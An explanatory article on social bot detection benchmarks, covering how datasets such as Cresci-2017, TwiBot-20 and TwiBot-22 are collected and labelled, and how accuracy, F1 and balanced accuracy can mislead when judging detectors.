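# Social bot detection benchmarks: how they are built, labelled and used to judge detectors

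## What a bot detection benchmark is and how detectors are scored on it

A social bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) adopt this broad definition in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, but companies, journalists and other researchers use slightly different ones, as *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* (2022) points out. A bot detection benchmark is a fixed collection of accounts, each labelled "bot" or "human". Researchers use it to train programs, called detectors, to tell the two apart, and then compare the results. Most benchmarks come from Twitter (now X), which for years gave researchers large amounts of data for free.

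Some bots are harmless and post generated art or captions for videos. Others are fake followers, which people buy to look popular, or post links to products, job offers and malicious sites in bulk. Political operators use bots to repeat a message until it looks widely shared. One well-known dataset includes accounts that promoted a candidate in Rome's 2014 mayoral election. Language models have since made fluent text easy to produce. X removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts in a July 2026 campaign against automated replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). A month later the company reported a network of 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, about 200 of which posted anti-AI content, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*.

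The worry for public debate is that a few operators can use bots to make an opinion look popular or spread a false story widely. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (Rodič, 2025) cites a study of Twitter in 2016 and 2017 that classed 6% of a sample of accounts sharing low-credibility articles as bots, but traced 31% of the tweets spreading such articles to them. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) fear that coordinated AI agents with lasting identities could fabricate a consensus.

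Researchers dispute how much any of this changes what people think or do. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that a Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, run mostly by people rather than software, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Cresci and colleagues see no scientific consensus on bots' influence. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres, 2026) looked for a different kind of harm. It followed core participants in the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests and found that the more contact a group had with bots at the peak, the more the ties among its human members thinned afterwards. This finding is an association, not an experimental result, and it depends on a detector having correctly separated the bots from the humans.

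### Why outsiders need benchmarks

Social media companies run their own detection systems and keep them secret. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* that these companies may also have reasons to misstate how many bots they host. Twitter said in its 2020 statement *Bot or not* that it drew on hundreds of signals. It dismissed the best-known outside tools as "an extremely limited approach" because they start from a person looking at public account information.

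In 2022, while Elon Musk was buying Twitter, he demanded proof that fewer than 5% of its users were fake. Chief executive Parag Agrawal replied that outsiders could not make this estimate because it required private information that Twitter could not share, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2022) reported in *Elon Musk just responded to the Twitter CEO with a poop emoji*. The argument is self-serving but has some merit, because a company can check an account's phone number or the network address it logs in from, which a researcher can't see on the profile page.

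Outside researchers have less access to platform data than they used to. X ended free research access in 2023, and a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for following public posts (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026). In July 2026, however, European regulators accepted a plan that gives X six months to open its public data to eligible researchers free of charge (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

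Public data still leaves out most of the information a platform holds. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, found that TikTok sends 186 data fields to a user's browser but gives researchers 32. Moderation labels were among the information that the platforms they audited had removed. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* announced separate rules for access to internal data in July 2025. Officials and platforms were still preparing for the first requests in May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

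A bot detection benchmark is a set of accounts that someone has collected, labelled and shared so that others can test detectors on the same accounts. Hays and colleagues found 58 papers that used at least one of the datasets they examined. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) traces the main line of benchmarks from Cresci-2017, a collection of spam and genuine accounts, through TwiBot-20, which covers 229,573 users, to TwiBot-22, which has close to a million labelled accounts. Only roughly 12,000 of the users in TwiBot-20 are labelled, and the rest serve only to fill in the network around them.

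### What a detector works from

*HOFA* (2023), a paper proposing a new detector, groups existing detectors by whether their main input is profile features, text, or the network of follows.

Feature-based detectors represent each account as a row of numbers. Hays and colleagues built a simple one that uses four counts: followers, accounts followed, tweets, and user-made lists that include the account. Their detector is a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes/no questions, such as "more than 50 followers?", that leads to a classification of the account as bot or human, and the forest combines the results of all its trees. An algorithm chooses the questions using the training data. Bot operators know about such detectors and can buy followers or fill in a biography to evade them.

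A text-based detector analyses an account's posts and sometimes its profile description. For example, a 2018 neural network that Sneha Kudugunta and Emilio Ferrara trained on tweets scored almost perfectly on Cresci-2017. Operators can counter such detectors by having bots copy posts from real people.

Graph-based detectors treat accounts as points and follows as lines between them. *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* (2025) describes a detector that looks for small patterns of follower and following links among a few accounts, called motifs, and combines the evidence from different motifs into a probability that an account is a bot. According to *HOFA*, graph-based methods have generally assumed that bots follow bots and humans follow humans. This assumption does not hold for bots that mostly follow real people.

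Many detectors mix these inputs, so the families describe a detector's main input and are not strict divisions. The largest early comparison is in *TwiBot-22* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset of that name. Researchers rebuilt 35 detectors and ran them on nine datasets, and the five best on both TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22 were all graph-based. BotBR, a 2025 system, also uses graph learning, together with account features, and *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* cites it for the best reported results on TwiBot-22. But most of the older datasets contain no follow network, so graph-based detectors can't show their strength on them, and the choice of benchmark partly determines which detectors can compete.

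### Training, testing and the scores

Researchers divide a benchmark into a training set, from which the detector learns, and a test set, which they use to score it. The detector classifies each test account without access to its label, and the researchers count how often its classifications match the labels. If they tested it on the training accounts, a detector could score perfectly by memorizing their labels. Some benchmarks, such as TwiBot-20, come with a fixed split, so that everyone tests on the same accounts. On others, researchers often use five-fold cross-validation. They split the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once.

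Suppose that a test set has 1,000 accounts, 100 labelled as bots and 900 as humans, and that an invented detector produces these verdicts:

| | Verdict "bot" | Verdict "human" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label "bot" | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Label "human" | 120 | 780 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Researchers call this a confusion table, and all the usual scores come out of it.

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the label: (80 + 780) / 1,000 = 86%.
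- Precision is the share of accounts flagged as bots whose label is "bot": 80 / 200 = 40%.
- Recall is the share of labelled bots that the detector flagged: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.53. An ordinary average would give 0.60; the harmonic mean stays closer to the lower of the two figures, so a detector cannot make up for terrible precision with excellent recall.
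- Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bots caught and the share of humans cleared: 80 / 100 is 80%, 780 / 900 is 86.7%, and the average is 83.3%.

A detector that calls every account human matches the label for all 900 humans and finds no bots. Its accuracy is 90%, four percentage points higher than that of the detector that found 80 bots. The accuracy from giving every account the more common label is called the majority-class baseline, and an accuracy score means little without it.

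| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented detector | 86% | 40% | 80% | 0.53 | 83.3% |
| Calls every account human | 90% | undefined | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| Calls every account a bot | 10% | 10% | 100% | 0.18 | 50% |

Precision is undefined in the middle row because the detector flagged no accounts. Balanced accuracy identifies both useless detectors because any method that ignores the account it is judging scores about 50%, whatever the mix of bots and humans.

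Hays and colleagues point out that F1 ignores the number of humans correctly cleared, 780 in the example. Where bots outnumber humans, a detector that labels every account a bot can therefore get a high F1. The proportion of bots varies a great deal between real benchmarks, as the next table shows. The counts for the two TwiBot datasets come from *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model*, after some filtering, and the others come from Hays and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from the counts.

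| Dataset | Humans | Bots | Majority-class baseline (accuracy) | F1 of calling every account a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang-2013 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 91% | 0.17 |
| TwiBot-22 | 612,329 | 81,432 | 88% | 0.21 |
| TwiBot-20 | 5,237 | 6,589 | 56% | 0.72 |
| Cresci-2017 | 3,474 | 10,894 | 76% | 0.86 |
| Midterm-2018 | 8,092 | 42,446 | 84% | 0.91 |

An F1 of 0.80 would be a strong result on TwiBot-22, but on Midterm-2018 it would be lower than the score from labelling every account a bot. The same detector's score also changes with the mix of bots and humans. If the invented test set had 800 more bots of the same kind, making 900 of each, and the detector still caught 80% of bots and cleared 86.7% of humans, its precision would rise from 40% to 86% and its F1 from 0.53 to 0.83. Its balanced accuracy would stay at 83.3%. That makes balanced accuracy the fairest of these figures for comparing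 results across datasets, though it is less useful for judging how many flagged accounts will be real people when bots are rare.

Most detectors give each account a score, often between 0 and 1, and somebody has to decide how high it must be for the account to count as a bot. The numbers in the confusion table depend on this cut-off. A stricter one usually mislabels fewer humans but misses more bots. Small changes can have a large effect. Li and colleagues classed between 42% and 55% of the accounts at the core of the protest network as bots, depending on where they set the cut-off between 0.65 and 0.75.

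### Labels and the ground truth

Every score above measures agreement with the labels, which may differ from the ground truth. Researchers use that term for what the accounts really are, which outsiders can seldom observe. In most datasets, the label records the opinion of a person who looked at the account; in others, it comes from a rule of thumb or an outside list. Hays and colleagues doubt that people can reliably identify bots, but still score detectors against the existing labels because nothing better is available. Agrawal said that even Twitter's internal estimates relied on "multiple human reviews", with private data to help the reviewers.

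Wrong labels can make a benchmark rank a worse detector above a better one. If 30 of the 900 accounts labelled as human in the 1,000-account example are actually bots that fooled the annotators, the true number of bots is 130. A flawless detector would flag all 130, but 30 of those would be counted as errors, giving it 97% accuracy, 77% precision and an F1 of 0.87. A second detector that had learned to reproduce the annotators' judgments exactly, including their mistakes, would miss 30 of the 130 bots but score 100% on every measure and rank first. Readers can't spot this error from the scores alone. They also need to know how the accounts were selected and labelled.

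## Deciding what counts as a bot and collecting accounts

### Which accounts belong in the bot class

Some benchmarks cover a narrower range of bots than Cresci and colleagues, whose definition includes partly automated accounts. *TwiBot-20* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the dataset of the same name, also treats bots as software that runs Twitter accounts, but limits its task to those that "pursue malicious goals".

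Whether an account is automated is a matter of fact, so two people with full information about it should agree. Cresci and colleagues recommend objective criteria like this one because they make labels more consistent. However, this criterion puts an automated earthquake alert in the same class as a spam network. Testing for malice is closer to what most people worry about, but annotators have to guess an operator's intentions from a profile page. Feng and colleagues did not apply their test of malice strictly. Their guidelines for annotators listed "highly automated activity" among the signs of a bot, along with phishing links and repeated tweets, so a harmless automated account could still be labelled a bot.

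Many accounts are run partly by software and partly by people. Akhtar, Ikram and colleagues (2023), in *False Information, Bots and Malicious Campaigns*, a survey of online manipulation, call these hybrid or "cyborg" accounts. Their example is a celebrity or media figure who uses software to post at set times. They reserve the word "bot" for accounts that are both fully automated and fake. Hays and colleagues note that neither "bot" nor "human" may be the right label for the accounts of institutions such as companies and universities.

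Whether a news agency's account counts as a bot when software posts every new headline with a link to the story depends on the definition. It is a bot under Cresci and colleagues' definition. It is not a target under Feng and colleagues' definition because the agency has no malicious goal, so it has to be labelled human, the only other label available. Akhtar and colleagues would not call it a bot either, since it isn't fake, but they would call it a cyborg if staff also posted by hand. *Broker Bots* (2014), a study of automated accounts during major news events, lists news bots as a kind of bot, but its annotators had instructions not to mark accounts that seemed to be "curated" by humans. The account's label in that study would depend on whether an editor picks the headlines, which someone reading the feed may be unable to tell.

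These differences affect detectors' scores. If a detector flags the news agency as a bot, that counts as correct on a test set that defines bots by automation and as an error on one that labels news feeds as human. Cresci and colleagues accuse two critics of bot research, Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil, of labelling headline feeds as human while assessing a widely used detector. They argue that such mismatches unfairly inflate a detector's false positives. The objection to the measurement is sound, but it is less help to someone using the detector to look for manipulation, for whom a flagged news agency is a mistake whatever definition the developers had in mind.

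Cresci and colleagues would prefer to replace the two labels with a continuous score for how automated an account is. A journalist who schedules a few posts a week would get a low score and the news agency a high one, and nobody would have to decide when a cyborg becomes a bot. The score would not settle the argument about intent, since the agency and a spam network could both score near the maximum. It also differs from the scores most detectors already give, which usually measure confidence that an account belongs in the bot class. Such a detector might give a cyborg 0.5, but it might give the same score to a fully automated account with too few posts to judge. The Twitter datasets in the table below all use two labels.

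### Looking where bots are likely to be

Dataset builders have no register of bots from which to draw a random sample. Cresci and colleagues argue that a uniform sample of all bots is close to impossible. Bots often come in botnets, groups of accounts that one operator controls, and the operators work hard to stay hidden. Nobody knows how many botnets remain undiscovered. Dataset builders therefore look where they expect to find bots.

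Researchers can look for bots among accounts that post about a heated topic. *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection* (2019) introduced Midterm-2018, which consists of accounts that used hashtags such as #2018midterms during the 2018 US midterm elections. Stock-2018 consists of accounts that tweeted heavily using cashtags, which work like hashtags for company shares. This method finds bots that are active on a topic researchers care about, but it misses bots that post about other things and fake followers, which don't need to post at all. Feng and colleagues criticise Midterm-2018 on these grounds, because it can't show whether a detector works outside politics.

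The Gilani-2017 dataset takes its accounts from Twitter's streaming interface, which delivered tweets as users posted them, so its builders did not have to choose a topic. Gilani, Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2017), in *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter*, divided accounts into four groups by number of followers before asking people to label them, which let them compare bots and humans of similar popularity. But this kind of sample misses accounts that only read or follow, and an account that posts a hundred times a day has a hundred times as many chances to appear as one that posts once. Bots are probably more likely to be sampled as a result, since they averaged 305 tweets per account and humans 231 in the version of the data used by *Understanding Transformers for Bot Detection in Twitter* (2021).

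Other researchers look for suspicious behaviour. In *RTbust*, Mazza, Cresci and colleagues (2019) collected 10 million retweets and plotted each account's retweets over time. They found one pattern typical of people and three that suggested automation. Their detector groups accounts with similar retweet timing and classes the large suspicious groups as bots. The resulting benchmark, RTbust-2019, has 693 hand-labelled accounts that retweeted Italian tweets.

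According to Hays and colleagues, Mazza and colleagues identified the bots in their dataset by suspicious retweet timing. This favours any detector that relies on timing, including Mazza and colleagues' own, which reached an F1 of 0.87, compared with at most 0.76 for its competitors. The method can't find bots that write their own posts or only follow people. Cresci and colleagues acknowledge that a detector for synchronised retweeting would probably be useless against bots that follow accounts in bulk.

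Feedback-2019 is a small dataset of roughly 500 accounts that users of Botometer, a public tool that scores Twitter accounts, reported as wrongly classified. It therefore has an unusual number of hard cases, but these were hard for Botometer in particular.

### Crawling the follow network

None of these methods automatically records who follows whom, which graph-based detectors need. A crawl does. It starts from one or more accounts, called seeds, looks up their followers and the accounts they follow, and then repeats the process with those accounts. TwiBot-20 came from a crawl that ran from July to September 2020:

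1. The researchers chose 40 seeds from politics, business, entertainment and sports. Some were famous, such as @SpeakerPelosi, @amazon, @samsmith and @StephenCurry30. Others were users who had commented under relevant tweets or were active in relevant hashtags.
2. They placed each seed in layer 0 and downloaded its profile, its 200 most recent tweets and its follow links.
3. The accounts at the other end of those links became layer 1. The researchers downloaded the same information for them, which led to layer 2, and did so again to reach layer 3.
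4. They stopped at layer 3, where they saved profiles and tweets but looked up no more links.
5. They merged the clusters that had grown from the different seeds.

Followed literally, this procedure would collect far more than the 229,573 accounts in TwiBot-20, since @amazon alone has millions of followers. The crawl must have kept only a small part of the links it found, so the network is sparse. Feng and colleagues count 455,958 follow relationships. A table in *TwiBot-22* implies exactly half that number, 227,979, after subtracting the links between accounts and their own tweets, so the larger figure probably counts each link twice, once from each end. The network would then have about one link per account, roughly as if the crawl had recorded little more than the link that led it to each account.

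Feng and colleagues call the TwiBot-20 network dense. MGTAB, another Twitter dataset with network data, has about 45 links per account (425,863 links among 9,443 accounts) in the version used in *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model*. TwiBot-20 gives a graph-based detector much less information about an account's connections.

The crawl also leaves out every account more than three steps from a seed, including bots that have not yet connected to anyone near a seed. Feng and colleagues reply that their seeds make the dataset more diverse than its predecessors. To support this, they trained a graph-based detector on only one of the four domains and found that it did worse on the full test set than when trained on all four. Some of the drop could be because a single domain provides fewer training accounts. But a different detector in the same paper kept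 most of its performance with a small part of the training data, so size may not be the main reason.

TwiBot-22 has a single seed, @NeurIPSConf, the account of a machine learning conference. Its creators were worried that an ordinary crawl would collect too many similar accounts, so they added rules for choosing among an account's neighbours, meaning the accounts it has a follow link with:

1. Starting with the seed, the program downloaded 2,000 of the account's neighbours.
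2. It picked one of seven profile fields at random. Five are numbers: the account's age in days, followers, accounts followed, tweets, and lists. The other two are yes/no fields: whether the account is verified, and whether its profile has a web link.
3. It picked one of two selection rules at random and used it to add six neighbours to the dataset.
4. It then picked, also at random, an account in the dataset whose neighbours it had not yet looked up, and started again.

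For a numerical field, the "distribution diversity" rule selects the *k* neighbours with the highest values, the *k* with the lowest, and *k* at random from the rest. For a yes/no field, it selects equal numbers of neighbours with each value.

"Value diversity" favours neighbours that differ from the account whose neighbours the program is looking at. If that account has the value *u* on a numerical field and a neighbour has the value *x*, the probability of selecting the neighbour is proportional to the difference between them:

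p(x) ∝ |u − x|

For a yes/no field, the rule selects neighbours with the opposite answer.

Suppose the field is follower count, and an account with 500 followers has three neighbours with 400, 1,000 and 100,500. The differences are 100, 500 and 100,000, so the neighbours' chances of being selected first are 0.1%, 0.5% and 99.4%. Follower counts vary so much that, for an ordinary account, this rule nearly always selects the most popular neighbour. Similarly, when an account is unverified, the yes/no version of the rule selects its verified neighbours. Of the million accounts in the finished dataset, 95,398 are verified. At the time, Twitter reserved the badge for notable people and organisations.

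These rules produce a varied sample, which exposes a detector to many kinds of account, but they also make unusual accounts much more common than they are on Twitter. The choice of seed seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Communities in the finished network had clusters of hashtags about the war in Ukraine, cybersecurity, and business in Spanish, so the crawl had moved well beyond machine learning. It still could not reach accounts without follow links, and it left out private accounts. The dataset stores only links to images and videos.

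In a second stage, from February to March 2022, the researchers added tweets, lists, hashtags and other kinds of connection. These additions account for most of the dataset's 170 million links. About 88 million links join a user to a tweet they posted, and 66 million join a tweet to a hashtag. Only 3.7 million, about 2%, are follow links.

### Joining bots and humans from different places

In each TwiBot dataset, the bots and humans came from a single crawl. Many older benchmarks instead combine groups of accounts that researchers had collected separately, often for other purposes.

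Cresci-2017 has nine parts. One contains fake followers that researchers had bought. Three contain newer spam bots, which promoted a mayoral candidate in Rome, an app called Talnts, and products on Amazon. Another four contain older spam bots that posted malicious links or job offers, or that tagged accounts posting such links. The ninth contains all the humans, who had answered a question from the researchers. The researchers had found them through an earlier project on using tweets to detect natural disasters.

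PAN-2019, made for a competition on recognising bots from their tweets, includes every part of Cresci-2015 and Cresci-2017, together with Varol-2017, Caverlee-2011 and some newly labelled accounts. Cresci-2015 is itself a combination of bought followers, Italian accounts that had used an election hashtag, and volunteers who followed an account called @TheFakeProject and passed a CAPTCHA. An account can therefore appear in three benchmarks, so researchers can easily train and test a detector on the same data by accident.

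Combining collections is a quick way to get many kinds of bot into one dataset, but an account's label then depends on which collection it came from, and a detector can score well by recognising the collection. Cresci and colleagues reply that this is mostly not the builders' fault, because bots in one botnet share a creator and a goal, so any sample of them will have peculiarities. This is a reasonable defence for the bots, but it doesn't apply to the humans, who don't belong to botnets. The humans in Cresci-2017 have something in common only because of how researchers found them.

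As a partial alternative, Yang-2013 took both classes from a single crawl of the network. It labelled accounts that had posted known malicious links as bots and drew the humans from the remaining accounts. This makes the two classes easier to compare, but a bot that had posted none of these links could end up among the humans.

### The main datasets side by side

The counts in the table below come mostly from Hays and colleagues for older datasets and from *TwiBot-22* for the two TwiBots. The figures for posts come from *TwiBot-22* and from Feng and colleagues. Bot shares are calculated from the counts. The year in a dataset's name is roughly its release year. "None" means the usual public copy has no such data.

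| Dataset | Humans | Bots | Bot share | Posts | Follow links | How researchers found the accounts | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caverlee-2011 | 19,276 | 22,223 | 54% | 5.6 million | None | Decoy accounts | Software with human review |
| Cresci-2015 | 1,957 | 3,351 | 63% | 2.8 million | 4.3 million | Three collections joined | CAPTCHA, hand labels, purchase |
| Cresci-2017 | 3,474 | 10,894 | 76% | 6.6 million | None | Nine collections joined | Mixed |
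| Gilani-2017 | 1,939 | 1,492 | 43% | None | None | Live stream of tweets | Four annotators |
| Midterm-2018 | 8,092 | 42,446 | 84% | None | None | Election hashtags | Dataset's authors |
| Stock-2018 | 6,174 | 7,102 | 53% | None | None | Heavy use of cashtags | Dataset's authors |
| RTbust-2019 | 340 | 353 | 51% | None | None | Retweets of Italian tweets | Dataset's authors |
| PAN-2019 | 2,060 | 2,060 | 50% | 0.4 million | None | Earlier datasets joined, with additions | Mixed |
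| TwiBot-20 | 5,237 | 6,589 | 56% | 33.5 million | 0.2 million | Crawl from 40 seeds | Mainly paid annotators |
| TwiBot-22 | 860,057 | 139,943 | 14% | 88.2 million | 3.7 million | Crawl from one seed | Rules and models |
| Reddit bots (2026) | 0 | 3,389 | 100% | Full histories | None | Lists of accounts users had rated | Users' votes |

The post and link counts for TwiBot-20 include those of its many unlabelled accounts. The post count for PAN-2019 comes from a copy with 11,568 accounts, whereas Hays and colleagues used 4,120. Most of the links in Cresci-2015 seem to lead to accounts outside the dataset, since *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* reports only 6,214 links among 1,741 accounts after filtering.

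Bots make up between 14% and 84% of the accounts in Twitter datasets. These differences come largely from where researchers looked and how many accounts of each class they chose to include, so none of these figures estimates prevalence, the share of bots in a whole population of accounts. Cresci and colleagues also warn that the accounts in a dataset are likely to be a few years older than its publication date. Cresci-2017, for example, includes bots from a 2014 election.

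The last row comes from *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026). Reddit users often answer an automated comment with "good bot" or "bad bot", and two websites count those replies as votes to rank the accounts. The researchers took every account with at least ten votes and retrieved its complete history from a public archive. They sorted the accounts into 18 types, including moderators, gaming bots and bots that discuss politics.

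The collection has no human class, so it can be used to measure how many of these bots a detector finds but not how many people it wrongly flags. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that it mainly contains long-lived, helpful bots. Most of the collection would not count as bots under TwiBot-20's definition. The accounts that would count are the most likely to be missing, because a covert account that gets "bad bot" replies may be gone before it reaches ten votes.

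### What other researchers receive

Some datasets come with full records. TwiBot-20, for example, contains each user's profile, tweets and follow links as they were in 2020. Others, such as Varol-2017, contain only account numbers and labels, so researchers have to download the profiles and posts from the platform again, a step known as rehydration. Hays and colleagues left Varol-2017 out of their comparison because so much time had passed since it was created.

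*BotSSCL* (2024), a paper proposing a new detector, tried in March 2023 to collect the accounts in two 2017 datasets again. It ended up with 2,074 of the 2,573 accounts in Varol-2017 and 2,315 of the 2,652 in its list for Gilani-2017. Part of the Gilani-2017 shortfall was 18 accounts removed because they had both a bot label and a human label.

Bots seem to disappear faster than people. *TwiBot-22* describes a copy of Gilani-2017 with 1,394 humans and 1,090 bots. The version in *BotSSCL* has 1,340 humans and 975 bots, which is 4% fewer humans and 11% fewer bots. The 18 removed accounts are too few to explain the gap. If the missing bots are mainly ones that Twitter had caught, the remaining bots are either harder to detect or people whom the annotators mislabelled as bots. Two teams that rehydrate the same list in different years will therefore test detectors on different sets of accounts.

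The surviving accounts have also changed. Najafi, Iannucci and colleagues note in *Social Media Data Toolkit* (2026) that data collected after the event usually lack deleted posts and describe each profile as it was on the day of collection. A dataset rehydrated in 2023 may thus combine a judgment about an account in 2017 with its 2023 follower count.

Even datasets with full records circulate in different versions. Many researchers get their data from the Bot Repository, an online collection associated with Botometer. Hays and colleagues found that the original files for Gilani-2017 and Caverlee-2011 had at least 35% more users than the copies there. Cresci-2015 has 5,301 accounts in *TwiBot-22*, but *RoGBot* (2025) describes it as 3,900 accounts, half of them human. Calling every account a bot would give 63% accuracy on the first version and 50% on the second. Cresci-2017 has 14,368 accounts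 in Hays and colleagues' study, 9,813 in the experiments of Feng and colleagues, and 11,017 in *RoGBot*, which used 8,386 of them after dropping the older kinds of bot to make the test harder. Scores that two papers report on "Cresci-2017" may therefore not be comparable.

The largest datasets are not freely available. Researchers have to apply to the maintainers from an institutional email address for the full versions of TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, a 2026 paper, uses neither full version because the application process could not be completed in time. The public sample of TwiBot-20 could not replace the full version because it has only 100 accounts and no labels.

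Making a new dataset has become harder too. A crawl like TwiBot-22's depended on the free access that X withdrew in 2023, and Reddit restricted its own free access that year. Najafi and colleagues describe researchers combining data from paid interfaces, web scraping, official data releases and user donations, all in different formats. These restrictions don't stop bot operators, who, as Cresci and colleagues point out, can run their accounts from cheap or virtual phones without using the official interfaces.

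Researchers keep using old datasets even when little is known about them. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* relied on a set of 1,387 human and 1,045 bot accounts from 2017 and 2018, circulated on the code-sharing site GitHub. The only information about the labelling is that someone reviewed the profiles by hand. The humans do not look like ordinary users, since 46% of them were verified, compared with 1% of the bots. The paper used this set to study how well detection will work against bots that write with language models, although the accounts in it are older than those models. According to the paper, there was still no public, hand-labelled dataset of confirmed language-model bots.

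## Labels given by people

In hand-labelled datasets, small procedural decisions determine whether an account gets a label and which one it gets. TwiBot-20 is a useful example because its paper describes each step.

### How TwiBot-20 got its labels

Feng and colleagues hired crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, through a company called Appen. The workers had to be active Twitter users and to read a guide, with examples, to five signs of a bot:

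- tweets that are irrelevant or unoriginal
- highly automated activity and use of Twitter's programming interface
- links to phishing sites or advertisements
- repeated tweets with identical content
- irrelevant links

Most of these are signs of spam, which people also post. A shop owner who types out the same advertisement every morning shows at least two of them, while a bot that copies varied posts from real people may show none.

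For TwiBot-20, five workers judged each account and could answer "bot", "human" or "undecided". Feng and colleagues mixed in test accounts that were clearly bots or clearly humans, and used answers only from workers who got more than 80% of these right. The test screens out people who click at random but doesn't measure skill on hard accounts. The 80% is a pass mark for workers, not an estimate of how many final labels are correct, although *TwiBot-22* later treated it as TwiBot-20's standard of accuracy.

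The final labels came from four steps:

1. If Twitter had verified an account, the researchers labelled it human.
2. If four of the five workers agreed on one of the remaining accounts, their verdict became the label.
3. The researchers sent simple questions by direct message to the accounts that were still unclear, and judged those that replied by their answers.
4. They examined the rest themselves and discarded any account on which they could not agree.

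TwiBot-20's verification rule labels every verified account human, but verification only confirms an account's identity, and its owner may still use software to write or schedule posts. Gilani and colleagues reported that the annotators' labels in Gilani-2017 suggested that large organisations such as CNN, BBC World and National Geographic ran some of the most popular bots. TwiBot-20 would label any such account human if it were verified. The rule also gives detectors a shortcut, since no verified account in the dataset can be labelled a bot.

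The four-of-five rule works well if workers make unrelated mistakes. If each worker is right about 80% of accounts, at least four of the five will be right about 74% of accounts and wrong about fewer than 1%, and the rest will go on to the next step. On harder accounts, where each worker is right only 60% of the time, the rule settles 42% of cases and gets a fifth of those wrong. Real workers probably do worse than this, because they have read the same guide and are looking at the same profile. A bot that fools one of them is likely to fool the others, so voting often won't correct the mistake.

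Labelling accounts as human if they answer a direct message favours accounts that someone checks. Cresci and colleagues warn that a cyborg can pass for human if this is the only test. Failing to reply is weak evidence that an account is a bot, because many people ignore questions from strangers. The method would also be less reliable today because a language model can answer simple questions.

Discarding the disputed accounts removes doubtful labels, but it also makes the benchmark easier. Suppose a detector is right about 95% of 900 clear accounts and 60% of 100 ambiguous ones. Its accuracy is 91.5% on all 1,000 accounts, but 95% without the ambiguous ones. Feng and colleagues do not report how many accounts they dropped. They collected 63,816 judgments, which at five per account would cover about 12,760 accounts, some 940 more than the 11,826 that have labels. They may therefore have dropped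 up to about 7% of the accounts, or fewer if some of the extra judgments came from workers who failed the test.

For *Sifting Robotic from Organic Text* (2015), two people separately classified 1,000 Twitter accounts. They disagreed on 0.79% of the humans and 9.89% of the cyborgs. A benchmark that drops disputed accounts will therefore lose cyborgs at a much higher rate than humans, and its scores will be a poor measure of how well a detector handles cyborgs.

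### Checking the labels against earlier research

To show that the labels are trustworthy, Feng and colleagues compared TwiBot-20's bots with descriptions of bots in earlier papers. One trait they checked was "reputation":

reputation = followers / (followers + accounts followed)

A celebrity with millions of followers scores close to 1, and an account that has 50 followers and follows 950 others scores 0.05. Earlier research had found that bots typically have low scores. About 60% of the bots in TwiBot-20 score below 0.5, and the humans generally score higher.

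Another trait was how random an account's screen name looks. The researchers calculated the probability of each pair of neighbouring characters across all the screen names in the dataset, then took the geometric mean of these probabilities for each name. Bots had slightly less likely names, as earlier work predicted. The paper's example is @Abolfaz54075615, which looks more like the given name Abolfazl, cut short and followed by digits, than a random string. Twitter has warned people not to assume that an account with a peculiar name is a bot.

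Earlier research suggested that bots would have tweeted more than humans, but the bots in TwiBot-20 had tweeted less. Feng and colleagues explain that bots now post in bursts and then lie dormant to avoid detection.

This check is partly circular. The researchers drew the workers' guide from earlier papers on bots, and the workers could see follower counts and screen names when judging each profile. If the workers believed that bots have few followers and odd names, their labels would match those traits whether or not the belief was true. The verification rule also contributes to the reputation result, because it labels famous accounts, which have many followers, as human. Feng and colleagues counted matching traits as support for the labels but concluded from mismatches that bots had changed, although wrong labels could also explain the mismatches.

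The check still has some value, because random labels would have produced no differences between the classes, and the guide's five signs did not include reputation or screen names. But it can't show whether the collection contains bots or just accounts that people take for bots.

Two years later, *TwiBot-22*, which has the same lead author, listed low annotation quality among TwiBot-20's faults and attributed it to crowdsourcing. Bot detection experts reviewed accounts from both datasets and agreed more often with the newer labels. This comparison doesn't depend on traits from older papers, but it isn't neutral, because expert judgments had guided the newer labels.

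### Agreement between annotators

Researchers often defend hand labels by reporting how often their annotators agreed. The figures vary widely, partly because annotators work under such different conditions.

To build the Varol-2017 dataset, described in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) used an existing detector to score about 14 million active English-language accounts. They picked 300 accounts at random from each of ten score bands, so the sample ran from obvious humans to obvious bots. Four volunteers labelled the 3,000 accounts after seeing examples of both classes. The researchers gave no precise instructions because they believed no simple set of rules would work. The volunteers spent an average of 33 seconds on each human and 37 on each bot.

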